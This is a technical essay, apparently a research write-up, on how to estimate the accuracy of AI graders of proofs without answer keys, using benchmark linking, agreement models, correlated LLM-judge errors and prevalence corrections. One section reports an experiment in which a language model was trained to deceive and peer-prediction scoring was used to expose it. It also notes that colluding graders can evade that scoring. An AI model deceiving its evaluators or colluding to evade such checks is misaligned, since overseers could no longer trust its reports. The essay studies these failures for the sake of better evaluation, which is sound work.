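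The panel can limit how much error accumulates by getting real keys at the highest level possible. Suppose referees or Lean can settle 100 proofs at level 4. The panel can then measure its level 4 graders directly, unaffected by mistakes from levels 1 to 3. If those graders are right 95% of the time, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. Only level 5 would depend on inherited keys, and under the same generous assumption its worst case would improve from 75% to about 90%.

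### Putting AI benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built something like a vertical scale for AI systems in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project of the research group Epoch AI with co-authors at Google DeepMind. AI benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so old and new systems have often taken quite different tests. They linked the tests through systems that had taken several of them. Their model is the two-parameter IRT formula, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item and the share of questions answered correctly in place of a chance of success. Each system has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (its discrimination). Setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale's zero and unit.

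They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks all at once, covering about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They left out any system with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the links depend on overlap. No system needs a score on every benchmark, but comparisons between very old and very new systems still depend on the systems in between.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture what an AI system can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. They checked the results in several ways:

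- The rankings broadly matched users' experience. GPT-5, for instance, came out above the earlier o3.
- Capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of systems' "time horizons", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR based on how long the tasks that a system can complete take people. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%.
- The model explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

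The errors also showed where one number was not enough to describe a system's ability. Anthropic's Claude systems tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual geography one, and some of Google's Gemini systems did the opposite.

The hard end of the scale was the least certain. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few systems had done well yet. Where scores are near zero, the curve is almost flat, so a tiny difference in score means a large difference in difficulty. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 1% instead of 2% raises the estimated difficulty by 0.7 units, which is more than the leading systems improved in a year (0.55 units). A score of 50% instead of 51% raises it by only 0.04 units.

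*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) examined individual links between versions of tests. Seven systems had results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new version against the old was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that slope, an eightfold improvement on the old version corresponds to about a twelvefold improvement on the new one, so joining the two series without adjustment would misstate the rate of progress.

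The slope of the link between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depends heavily on the unit used for scores. Using the six systems tested on both, Costa found a slope of 0.98 with log-odds, 1.31 with raw percentages and 1.98 with logarithms of the scores. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would require roughly 23 to 31 systems in common, far more than either link had.

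In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) extended the approach to much sparser data. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 versions of AI systems on 148 benchmarks, only 10.3% of the possible scores. They gave each benchmark a curve much like Ho and colleagues', and gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions so that near-duplicates would not dominate. They call putting scores on one scale "score equating", but under the stricter definitions used in educational testing it is linking, because a score on an easy benchmark can't replace a score on a hard one.

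Their main check was stronger than a comparison with users' impressions. They withheld whole families of related benchmarks, fitted the scale to the rest, and tested whether it predicted how systems would rank on the withheld ones. On the larger of two sets of systems, the average rank correlation was 0.80 with all the available benchmarks and 0.77 with only a standard selection of ten. A simpler linear model predicted the rankings about as well (0.82). The check tests only the order of systems, so it can't show whether the distances on the scale are right.

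These scales place AI systems using tests that someone could mark, and they can't supply missing answer keys. A panel could use the same method for graders, with sets of keyed proofs in place of benchmarks and each grader's accuracy in place of a score. But a set of ungradable proofs would have no accuracy figures to enter, so the software would leave its difficulty at the analyst's starting value.

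## What agreement between graders can show without a key

Even when a proof is too hard to grade reliably, graders can give verdicts on it, and a panel can count how often those verdicts agree. Graders who are usually right will usually agree, while graders who guess at random between "right" and "wrong" will agree only half the time, so agreement is some evidence of accuracy. To estimate accuracy from agreement, the panel has to assume something about how the graders' mistakes are related, and the verdicts alone can't confirm that assumption.

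### From agreement to accuracy

The simplest case has two equally accurate graders who say only "correct" or "flawed". They are as likely to err on correct proofs as on flawed ones, and one grader's mistakes are independent of the other's. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

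If the graders agree on 68% of the proofs, the square root is 0.6 and p is 0.80. The equation has a second solution, 0.20, because graders who are wrong 80% of the time agree just as often. To rule out 0.20, the panel must assume that its graders do better than chance.

Suppose that 10% of the proofs fool both graders, while each grader's overall accuracy stays at 80%. Each must then be right on about 89% of the other proofs (0.80/0.90), where they agree about 80% of the time. Total agreement rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82, and the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. The table shows how the estimate changes with the share of proofs that fool both.

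| Proofs that fool both graders | True accuracy | Agreement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The formula roughly counts shared mistakes as correct verdicts. A more sophisticated formula wouldn't help, because two graders' verdicts are the same whether they both miss a flaw in a proof or both rightly accept a sound one.

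### Separate error rates for each grader

With three graders, the panel no longer has to assume that all are equally accurate. If errors are independent and symmetric, 2a − 1 for any pair equals the product of the two graders' values of 2p − 1. For graders A, B and C, this gives

(2p_A − 1)² = (2a_AB − 1)(2a_AC − 1) / (2a_BC − 1)

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, went further and let each observer have a different error rate for each possible true answer. They had patient records in mind, where the true response may be unknown. Applied to proofs, their algorithm could start by treating the majority verdict as the key and estimating each grader's rates of false accepts and false rejects against it. It then uses those rates to recompute the chance that each proof is correct, giving better graders more weight, and repeats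 both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose a proof has even odds of being correct before grading. If a grader who is right 90% of the time accepts it and two who are right 60% of the time reject it, the odds that it is correct become 9 to 1.5 × 1.5, or 4 to 1.

Medical testing has the same problem when no test is perfect. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers give both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain this by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent counts in the data. Two graders can return four combinations of verdicts on a proof. The four counts must add up to the number of proofs, so each collection of proofs gives only three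 independent counts. Two collections give six, which equals the number of unknowns, since there are two error rates for each grader and one share of correct proofs for each collection.

| Design | Independent counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, one collection of proofs | 3 | 5 |
| Three graders, one collection | 7 | 7 |
| Two graders, two collections | 6 | 6 |

The last two designs can give a unique answer, provided the panel again assumes that its graders beat chance. (The formula for two graders worked with one collection only because it assumed that all four error rates were equal.)

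*Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of brucellosis tests in Tanzanian livestock, lists three assumptions behind the design with two populations. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must err independently among animals with the same true exposure status. A proof panel would struggle to meet the first two together. If it takes one collection from a strong AI system and one from a weak system, the shares of correct proofs should differ, but the graders' error rates probably would too. Zhou and colleagues found that graders may miss far more of a stronger system's errors. If the panel picks two similar collections, the shares may be close together, and Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can then perform very poorly.

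The hardest assumption to defend is that graders make mistakes independently. In the invented example below, 10% of the proofs fool both A and B, while C's mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

| Grader | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if A and B share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 80% |

A and B now agree on 82% of the proofs instead of 68%, and each still agrees with C on 74%. The method counts the extra agreement as evidence of skill and lowers its estimate of C's accuracy because C doesn't share it, so C, the best grader, is rated the worst. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) studies how dependent errors like those of A and B affect estimates for medical tests.

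An analyst can add terms that allow for dependence between graders, but Lewis and Torgerson point out that each term uses up an independent count. The design with three graders already uses all of its counts. More graders supply more counts, but if every grader misses the same flaw, a model in which the flaw doesn't exist fits the verdicts equally well.

### Adding difficulty to the model

Graders can agree more often than the formula predicts even if no proof misleads them. Suppose two graders are always right on half of the proofs and right 60% of the time on the other half, and that their mistakes are independent within each half. Their accuracy is 80%. They agree on 76% of the proofs, from which the formula estimates an accuracy of 86%. The estimate is 6 points too high only because the proofs differ in difficulty.

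GLAD, a model that Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, published in 2009, therefore gives each item its own difficulty. They describe it as a version of item response theory for cases in which nobody knows the correct answers. It estimates the truth about each item, the item's difficulty and each grader's ability together:

P(verdict is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability / difficulty))

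Difficulty is always positive. A grader of ability 2 is 88% accurate at a difficulty of 1, 62% at 4 and 52% at 20. A grader with negative ability can tell the two classes apart but reverses the labels.

The verdicts alone don't give GLAD a unique solution. Doubling every ability and every difficulty changes no predictions, and neither does reversing the sign of every ability while swapping "correct" and "flawed" on every item. Whitehill and colleagues deal with both problems by using priors, including one that centres abilities on 1 and so assumes that most graders are better than chance. An analyst who knows the right answers for some items can also fix those answers in advance, which may improve the other estimates.

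They tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which 20 online workers had labelled as showing enjoyment or mere politeness. Its answers matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote. In a simulation where half the images were hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. But every simulated labeller was right more than half the time, even on the hard images. In GLAD's model, the accuracy of any grader with positive ability also stays above one half, however hard the item. The model therefore cannot represent a proof that most good graders misjudge, and GLAD would treat their shared verdict as correct.

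### Graders of known ability, proofs of unknown truth

Inference is easier for a proof panel than for Whitehill and colleagues' workers, because we can first measure the graders' abilities on keyed proofs. We can then hold those abilities fixed and infer only whether each ungradable proof is correct and how hard it is to grade.

In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a grader's verdict is right equal ability minus difficulty. If a grader accepts a proof, that amount counts towards the proof being correct, and if the grader rejects it, the same amount counts against. For a given difficulty,

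log-odds that the proof is correct = log-odds beforehand + (sum of ability − difficulty over graders who accept) − (sum of ability − difficulty over graders who reject)

The difficulty is unknown, so the software calculates the probability of the verdicts at every plausible difficulty, first assuming the proof is correct and then assuming it is flawed. It averages each set of probabilities, giving more weight to the difficulties that seemed likely beforehand, and compares the two averages.

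In the invented example below, 20 graders split evenly, so a majority vote would be tied.

| | Ten weaker graders (ability 0) | Ten stronger graders (ability 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 3 | 7 |
| Reject | 7 | 3 |

The abilities of the graders who accept add up to 14, and those of the graders who reject add up to 6. Ten graders are on each side, so the difficulty cancels and the log-odds are 8, entirely because the stronger graders tend to accept. If the panel started with even odds that the proof was correct, the odds are now about 3,000 to 1 in favor.

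If all graders are equally able, that evidence disappears. In the earlier example, 15 of 20 graders with an ability of 0 accept a proof. The proof could be easy and correct or hard and flawed, and which is more likely depends on how difficult the panel expected it to be. The table assumes even odds beforehand that the proof is correct, and normally distributed difficulties with a standard deviation of 1.

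| Average difficulty expected beforehand | Odds after 15 of 20 graders accept |
|---|---|
| −1 | 6 to 1 that the proof is correct |
| 0 | even |
| 1 | 6 to 1 that the proof is flawed |

A panel that expects research proofs to be hard would use something like the last row, and would side with the five graders who rejected the proof. If accuracy can't fall below one half, 15 acceptances out of 20 always favour the conclusion that the proof is correct. The panel can't work out the right floor for accuracy from its easier keyed proofs, so its choice of floor may decide whether it accepts the proof.

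The method also fails when accuracy is close to one half, because each verdict then carries almost no information. To reach odds of 100 to 1, a panel needs on average about three independent graders if each is right 90% of the time, but about 230 if each is right 55% of the time.

The inference can also favor the wrong verdict. The table with the 20 graders could describe a flawed proof that convinces stronger graders more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel found a similar pattern on a few science questions, where accuracy fell as ability rose. The calculation would still give odds of 3,000 to 1 that the proof is correct. If the panel then scored its graders against the inferred verdicts, the stronger ones would appear to have been right. Keyed proofs can show how often such reversals happen among proofs that experts can settle, but the rate may be higher among proofs they can't.

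### How many independent graders a panel contains

All these calculations go wrong if graders share mistakes, and several studies have measured how much AI graders do. The usual summary is the effective number of graders. Suppose each grader's errors have variance s² and the errors of any two graders have correlation r. The average error of k graders then has variance

(s² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average error of n independent graders would have variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

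n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so adding more graders of the same kind eventually does little to increase n. The two correlations in the table come from studies of AI graders.

| Graders | Effective number if r = 0.206 | Effective number if r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 4.9 | 2.6 |

The higher figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine LLMs from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The key for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The nine LLMs were equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single LLM (71.8%), whereas independent graders with the same error rates would have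 reached about 94%. All nine LLMs were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the graders had been independent. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Asking the LLMs to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than majority vote on these items (70.7%), but slightly better on another data set (89.5% against 88.7%). By Kohli's estimate, ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on tasks like these, so people also share mistakes, but less than the LLMs do.

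Some of this correlation might come from difficulty rather than shared misconceptions. The graders who were always right on half of the proofs and right 60% of the time on the rest made independent mistakes at each level of difficulty, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Errors have a correlation of 0.26 among graders who are 80% accurate overall and all misgrade the same 6% of the proofs. A majority vote of 1,000 graders of the first kind would be right about nearly every proof, but a majority of the second kind would be wrong about 6% however many graders voted. Kohli checked for this by sorting items into three levels of difficulty, which explained only 6.8% of the shortfall from 94%. But the levels were based on how much people disagreed, and people and LLMs often find different items hard.

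*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the lower correlation in the table. Its ten graders were five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, choosing the better of two answers. The variance of their average error was equal to that of 3.51 independent graders. Hossain and colleagues stress that this number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, and their comparison on 400 pairs of answers shows why.

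| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight graders | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% (ties count as wrong) |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models made few mistakes, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their mistakes were independent. The correlation among frontier models was almost unchanged after adjusting for how hard each pair was for the small models. The average correlation between a frontier model and a small one was only 0.07, so a panel that mixes the two provides more independent evidence. However, mixed panels did not produce the best majority verdicts in this test.

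A higher effective number can accompany worse verdicts. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of the pairs, choosing pairs where the reversal would make graders with a strong bias towards the first or second position wrong. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority became less reliable.

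On a much larger scale, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of 71 LLMs both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

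They also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An invented example shows how both errors arise. A grader answers 80% of the questions correctly and grades two models, which answer 60% and 90% correctly. In each pairing of grader and model, the weaker one misses every question the stronger one misses, and when both are wrong they choose the same option 60% of the time. The weaker model scores 72%, which is its own 60% plus 0.6 × 20% for shared mistakes. The stronger model scores 86%, which is the 80% that both answered correctly plus 0.6 × 10% for shared mistakes. A panel that uses its best current grader as the key would therefore understate any improvement in the next one.

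All these error correlations come from items with keys, because nobody can tell whether two graders are both wrong without knowing the right answer. The r used for ungradable proofs therefore has to come from keyed ones. If harder proofs cause more graders to err together, that r will be too low, and agreement will seem like stronger evidence than it is.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction takes a different approach, scoring each answer by how well it helps to predict other people's or models' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to LLMs. A separate and possibly much weaker LLM, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without and then with another participant's answer in view. The second participant's score is

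ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer)

If seeing a grader's report on a proof raises the expert's probability for another grader's report from 20% to 50%, the score is ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If the probability drops to 10% instead, the score is −0.69.

The method estimates which participants are more informative than others, but not how accurate any of them is. Its guarantee applies to participants that try to maximise their scores. If they and the expert all share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by departing from it alone. No other equilibrium gives participants higher scores. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for participants with different beliefs, provided the pool is large and everyone's beliefs come from the same population. They don't cover collusion, in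 which several participants depart from honesty together.

In their experiments, they trained a model of 8 billion parameters to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. Training it with a signal from an expert of only 135 million parameters then restored most of the lost accuracy. The average scores had a correlation with real accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. When two or three of four participants were deceptive, one expert gave the deceptive ones higher scores, though a smaller expert still mostly scored the honest ones higher.

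The result for mathematics is encouraging for a proof panel, but an honest answer may still be wrong. If several graders sincerely believe that a flawed step is valid, their reports will predict each other well and earn high scores. Peer prediction could therefore help expose a grader that lies or makes little effort, but not a mistake that most graders share.

### A difficulty scale without correct answers

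Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, builds an IRT scale from similar information. An LLM tries to tell pairs of responses that come from the same system apart from pairs that come from different systems. Its rate of correct "same" judgements minus its rate of false ones gives a score for the pair. A system's score on an item is the average over its pairings with all the other systems, and the model is simply

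score = ability − difficulty

The model doesn't use a logistic curve, because the scores already lie between −1 and 1 and Robertson found that a curve fitted them less well. Its main assumption is additivity, meaning that the gap between two systems is the same on every item. Robertson tested this by comparing the gap on one item with the gap on another. The gaps typically differed by 0.08 to 0.15, so the assumption holds roughly.

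With a third of the scores, the method ranked 30 systems almost as it did with the full set (a rank correlation of 0.97). But "ability" here means how distinctive and informative a system's responses are, and "difficulty" means how little an item reveals this, so neither gives the chance of a correct verdict.

How well the scale tracks quality depends on the task. Robertson measured how often it ranked a faithful system above one that had deliberately distorted its output or made little effort. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The scale did so 97% of the time for summaries of medical papers and 94% for translations, but only 65% for reviews of research papers, the closest of the three tasks to refereeing a proof.

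### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement can show that graders have made mistakes without any assumption about independence, ability or difficulty. If one grader accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this into a general test. The user sets a standard, such as being right more than half the time on every type of item. For each possible set of counts of the item types in the answer key, software checks whether all the graders could have met the standard. If no set of counts allows this, at least one grader must be below the standard.

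The test assumes only that each item has a correct answer. It can't identify the grader at fault, because a different grader may fail under each possible key, and it doesn't show which verdicts are right.

Corrada-Emmanuel's worked example seems to contain an error. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing A, B or a tie for each pair. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the graders can't both have been right more than half the time on all three types of pair (A better, B better and tied), but the published counts are consistent with both having done so.

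| First grader's choice | Second grader's choice | Number of pairs | A possible key |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 10 | B |
| A | B | 2 | B |
| Tie | B | 6 | B |
| A | A | 3 | A |
| Tie | A | 1 | Tie |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

With this key, the first grader is right on 10 of the 18 B items and on all the non-B items. The second is right on every item except one of the four ties. Both meet the standard, so the alarm should not go off. The reasoning behind the test is still sound.

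A panel can apply the same logic by hand to yes/no verdicts. Suppose it requires each grader to be right on at least 90% of 100 ungradable proofs, and two graders disagree on 30. Together they made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one of them made 15 or more and is below the standard. If they had disagreed on 20 or fewer, both could have met it.

The same argument limits the average accuracy of a whole panel. On any proof, either the majority or the minority is wrong, so the share of graders who are right is at most the share in the majority and at least the share in the minority. If the majority averages 80% of the graders, the panel's average accuracy on those proofs is between 20% and 80%, however the mistakes are related.

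For the two graders who agreed on 68% of the proofs, these limits are 16% and 84%. The estimate of 80% also required the assumptions about chance, symmetry and independence. The limits move further apart as graders agree more, reaching 0% and 100% for a panel that is unanimous on every proof.

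## Predictions of grader accuracy checked against answers found later

A grader's accuracy on questions with answer keys can be used to predict its accuracy on questions without them, and anyone can check the prediction if the right answers are found later. The closest thing to a large test of such predictions is *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which uses 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The researchers measured AI graders on an exam with an answer key, ran one of them on LLMs' answers to the unsolved questions, and asked experts to check the answers that grader accepted.

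### From an exam to unsolved questions

The 500 questions came from a pool of about 3 million. Rules about age, views and votes cut the pool to 33,916, LLM filters cut it to 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final set. About 350 of the questions are in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

Nie, Liu and colleagues took their exam questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Five LLMs each answered 100 of its questions, and 13% of the answers were correct. The table shows how some of the graders did without seeing the answer keys. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

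| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Share of correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, one plain prompt | 22% | 13% | 91% |
| o3, one plain prompt | 58% | 21% | 78% |
| o3, three-stage pipeline | 82% | 31% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pipelines, both must accept | 85% | 40% | 25% |
| Rejecting everything | 87% | none accepted | 0% |

In the three-stage pipeline, o3 first works out what question the answer would fit and compares it with the real one. It then checks facts and logic, and finally correctness. Each stage involves three judgements, and a single negative one is enough to reject the answer. Adding two more rounds lowered both precision and the share of correct answers accepted, so a panel can't assume that the answers it accepts are more likely to be correct under a stricter procedure.

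I am cautious about the accuracy figures here because a grader that rejected everything would have been more accurate than all the others, as the last row of the table shows.

That matters for the one test of transfer that Nie, Liu and colleagues ran before turning to the unsolved questions. They collected 30 Stack Exchange questions that had accepted answers, chosen by the same criteria, and ran the same graders on them unchanged. The graders' accuracy was close to their accuracy on the exam. But where most answers are wrong, accuracy mainly reflects how often a grader rejects answers, so two sets of questions can give similar accuracies and quite different precisions. The sample was also small and included only questions that somebody had managed to answer.

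### What the experts found

The three-stage o3 pipeline produced the pass rates on the unsolved questions, so the forecast to check is its 31% precision, not the two-model version's 40%. Eight LLMs answered the questions, and the pipeline accepted at least one answer to 144 of them. Experts, including some of the people who asked the questions, checked 91 of the 144 and accepted answers to 10, six of them in mathematics. A common fault in the rejected answers was a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, which the pipeline missed.

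Ten out of 91 is 11%, far below 31%, but the true gap may be smaller because the 91 were not a random sample. Nie, Liu and colleagues warn that wrong answers are overrepresented among those checked, since it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right. If we count answers instead of questions, the pipeline accepted 193, and experts checked 106 of those and approved 11. Precision is therefore between 6%, if the other 87 are all wrong, and 51%, if they are all right.

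If precision had stayed at 31%, about 60 of the 193 answers would be correct, and experts would have settled 71% of the wrong answers but only 18% of the correct ones. A gap that large is possible, since a made-up citation takes minutes to expose while a new proof may take weeks to referee.

Precision also depends on the share of answers that are correct. The exam figures imply that the pipeline accepted 22 of 64 correct answers (34%) and 49 of 432 wrong ones (11%). The table holds those two rates fixed and varies the share of correct answers.

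| Share of answers that are correct | Share the pipeline accepts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 75% |
| 13% (the exam) | 14% | 31% |
| 4% | 12% | 11% |
| 1% | 12% | 3% |

The pass rates show that the pipeline's error rates on the unsolved questions differed from those on the exam. The 11% precision that the experts found isn't enough to show this, because a pipeline with exactly the same error rates as on the exam would also have a precision of 11% if 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were correct.

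### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A grader's pass rate is a mixture of correct answers that it accepts and wrong answers that it accepts:

pass rate = (share correct × true accept rate) + (share wrong × false accept rate)

Solving for the share of correct answers gives

share correct = (pass rate − false accept rate) / (true accept rate − false accept rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies how the correction behaves with AI graders. The next table shows the published pass rates after this correction, using the pipeline's exam error rates.

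| LLM that wrote the answers | Pass rate | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 15.0% | 16% |
| o3 | 8.8% | −11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | −28% |
| o4-mini | 5.0% | −28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.2% | −40% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.4% | −43% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.2% | −44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | −49% |

Seven of the eight estimates are negative, which is impossible. A grader that accepts 11% of wrong answers, and a larger share of correct ones, has to accept at least 11% of any set of answers. Chance might explain the result for o3, because the exam's false accept rate is based on 432 wrong answers and could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%. But chance can't plausibly explain the results for the six LLMs that had 5% or less of their answers accepted.

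The choice of LLMs does not seem to be responsible either. Four of them had also supplied exam answers, and together their answers passed in 100 of 2,000 attempts, whereas the exam rates imply at least 227. To explain that shortfall, the fifth LLM from the exam, o3-mini, would have to account for about two-thirds of the wrong exam answers that the pipeline accepted, but its share was not that large.

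A small check suggests the same. Reviewers judged four LLMs' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions, including answers that the pipeline had rejected. Only one of the 100 answers was correct. The pipeline accepted the correct answer and two of the 99 wrong ones, while the exam rate would predict about 11 wrong answers accepted. The reviewers also assessed the pipeline's reasoning, which may have swayed them.

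The pipeline's false accept rate probably fell by half or more from the exam to the unsolved questions. Some of the difference may come from errors in the exam's answer key, because accepting a correct answer counts as a false accept when the key is wrong. The unsolved questions also often need a long argument, which gives a grader more places to find fault than a short exam answer.

This is good news for a panel worried about false accepts, but it doesn't show how often the pipeline rejects correct answers. Apart from the one correct answer in the small check, nobody knows how many it rejected. Suppose the checked answers are representative and about 20 of the 193 accepted answers are correct. If the pipeline still accepts 34% of correct answers, it rejected about 40 others. If it became stricter with all answers and accepts only 10% of correct ones, it rejected about 180. Both cases produce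 the same pass rates and the same precision.

The project's website doesn't settle the matter. Its leaderboard, on the page *About Unsolved Questions*, includes GPT-5 but gives the number of solved questions as 10. GPT-5 has the highest pass rate, with 88 of 500 answers accepted, but none of those answers has been confirmed as correct, possibly just because experts had checked few of them.

### When the correction is unstable

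The correction divides by the difference between the true and false accept rates, known as Youden's J. For the o3 pipeline J is 0.34 − 0.11, or 0.23, so any error in the top line of the formula becomes more than four times as large. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate variance for the estimate:

variance ≈ (1/J²) × [p(1 − p)/M + c²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − c)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

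p is the pass rate among M graded answers, and c is the share that are correct. The true accept rate s is estimated from n₁ correct keyed answers, and the false accept rate f from n₀ wrong ones. For o3-pro, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so its estimate of 16% would be nearly useless even if the exam rates had still applied. Grading more answers shrinks only the first term in the square brackets.

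The formula also assumes that the keyed answers represent the new ones within each class. The grader must catch wrong keyed answers at the same rate as wrong new ones, and accept correct keyed answers at the same rate as correct new ones. Fiedler shows that this assumption can fail when only the LLM writing the answers changes. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, J was 0.38 for one small LLM's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying one set of error rates to both LLMs in biology could make the less accurate one look better, with high apparent confidence.

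When answer keys are expensive but obtainable, the correction may not save work. Choi, Kuai and colleagues compared the correction with paying people to check a random sample of answers. On one text benchmark, the correction needed fewer human labels than random checking for only 6 of 56 pairings of grader and graded model, and on a benchmark with images it never needed fewer.

### Hiding the hardest keys

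A panel can test its own forecasts without waiting for anyone to solve an open problem. It takes its hardest keyed proofs, hides their keys, and treats them as ungradable:

1. Choose the proofs to hide by something other than the graders' verdicts, such as their source or the level of the problem.
2. Fit the graders' abilities and the accuracy curves to the remaining proofs.
3. Estimate the grading difficulty of the hidden proofs from their features or from experts' impressions.
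4. Write down each grader's predicted rates of false accepts and false rejects, with margins of error.
5. Uncover the keys and compare.

The panel has to fix the model and the features before the last step so that it can't keep adjusting them until the forecast fits. It should also make a simpler forecast, that accuracy will be the same as on the hardest proofs left in the set. If the full method does no better than that, the difficulty estimates haven't improved the forecast.

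Existing benchmarks contain most of the data for such a test. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran the same graders on undergraduate competition problems from the Putnam, olympiad proofs from *Hard2Verify*, and research proofs from First Proof. The paper's system, OSVerify, splits a proof into parts and has an LLM propose possible errors in each. A second step judges 16 times whether each proposed error is real and serious. OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" judgements on any error reaches a threshold.

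Two fairly weak LLMs were chosen as graders to simulate problems beyond a grader's ability. In a Rasch model, using weaker graders is a reasonable substitute for using harder proofs, because the chance of a correct grade depends only on the difference between the grader's ability and the proof's difficulty. But this assumes that weak graders fail on research proofs in the same way that strong graders fail on still harder work.

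The table gives the share of flawed proofs that each grader rejected while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of the correct ones.

| Grader | Putnam | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes on the whole proof | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with extra training | 90% | 83% | 62% |
| gpt-5-mini, 16 votes on the whole proof | 58% | 83% | 43% |
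| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 83% | 86% | 60% |

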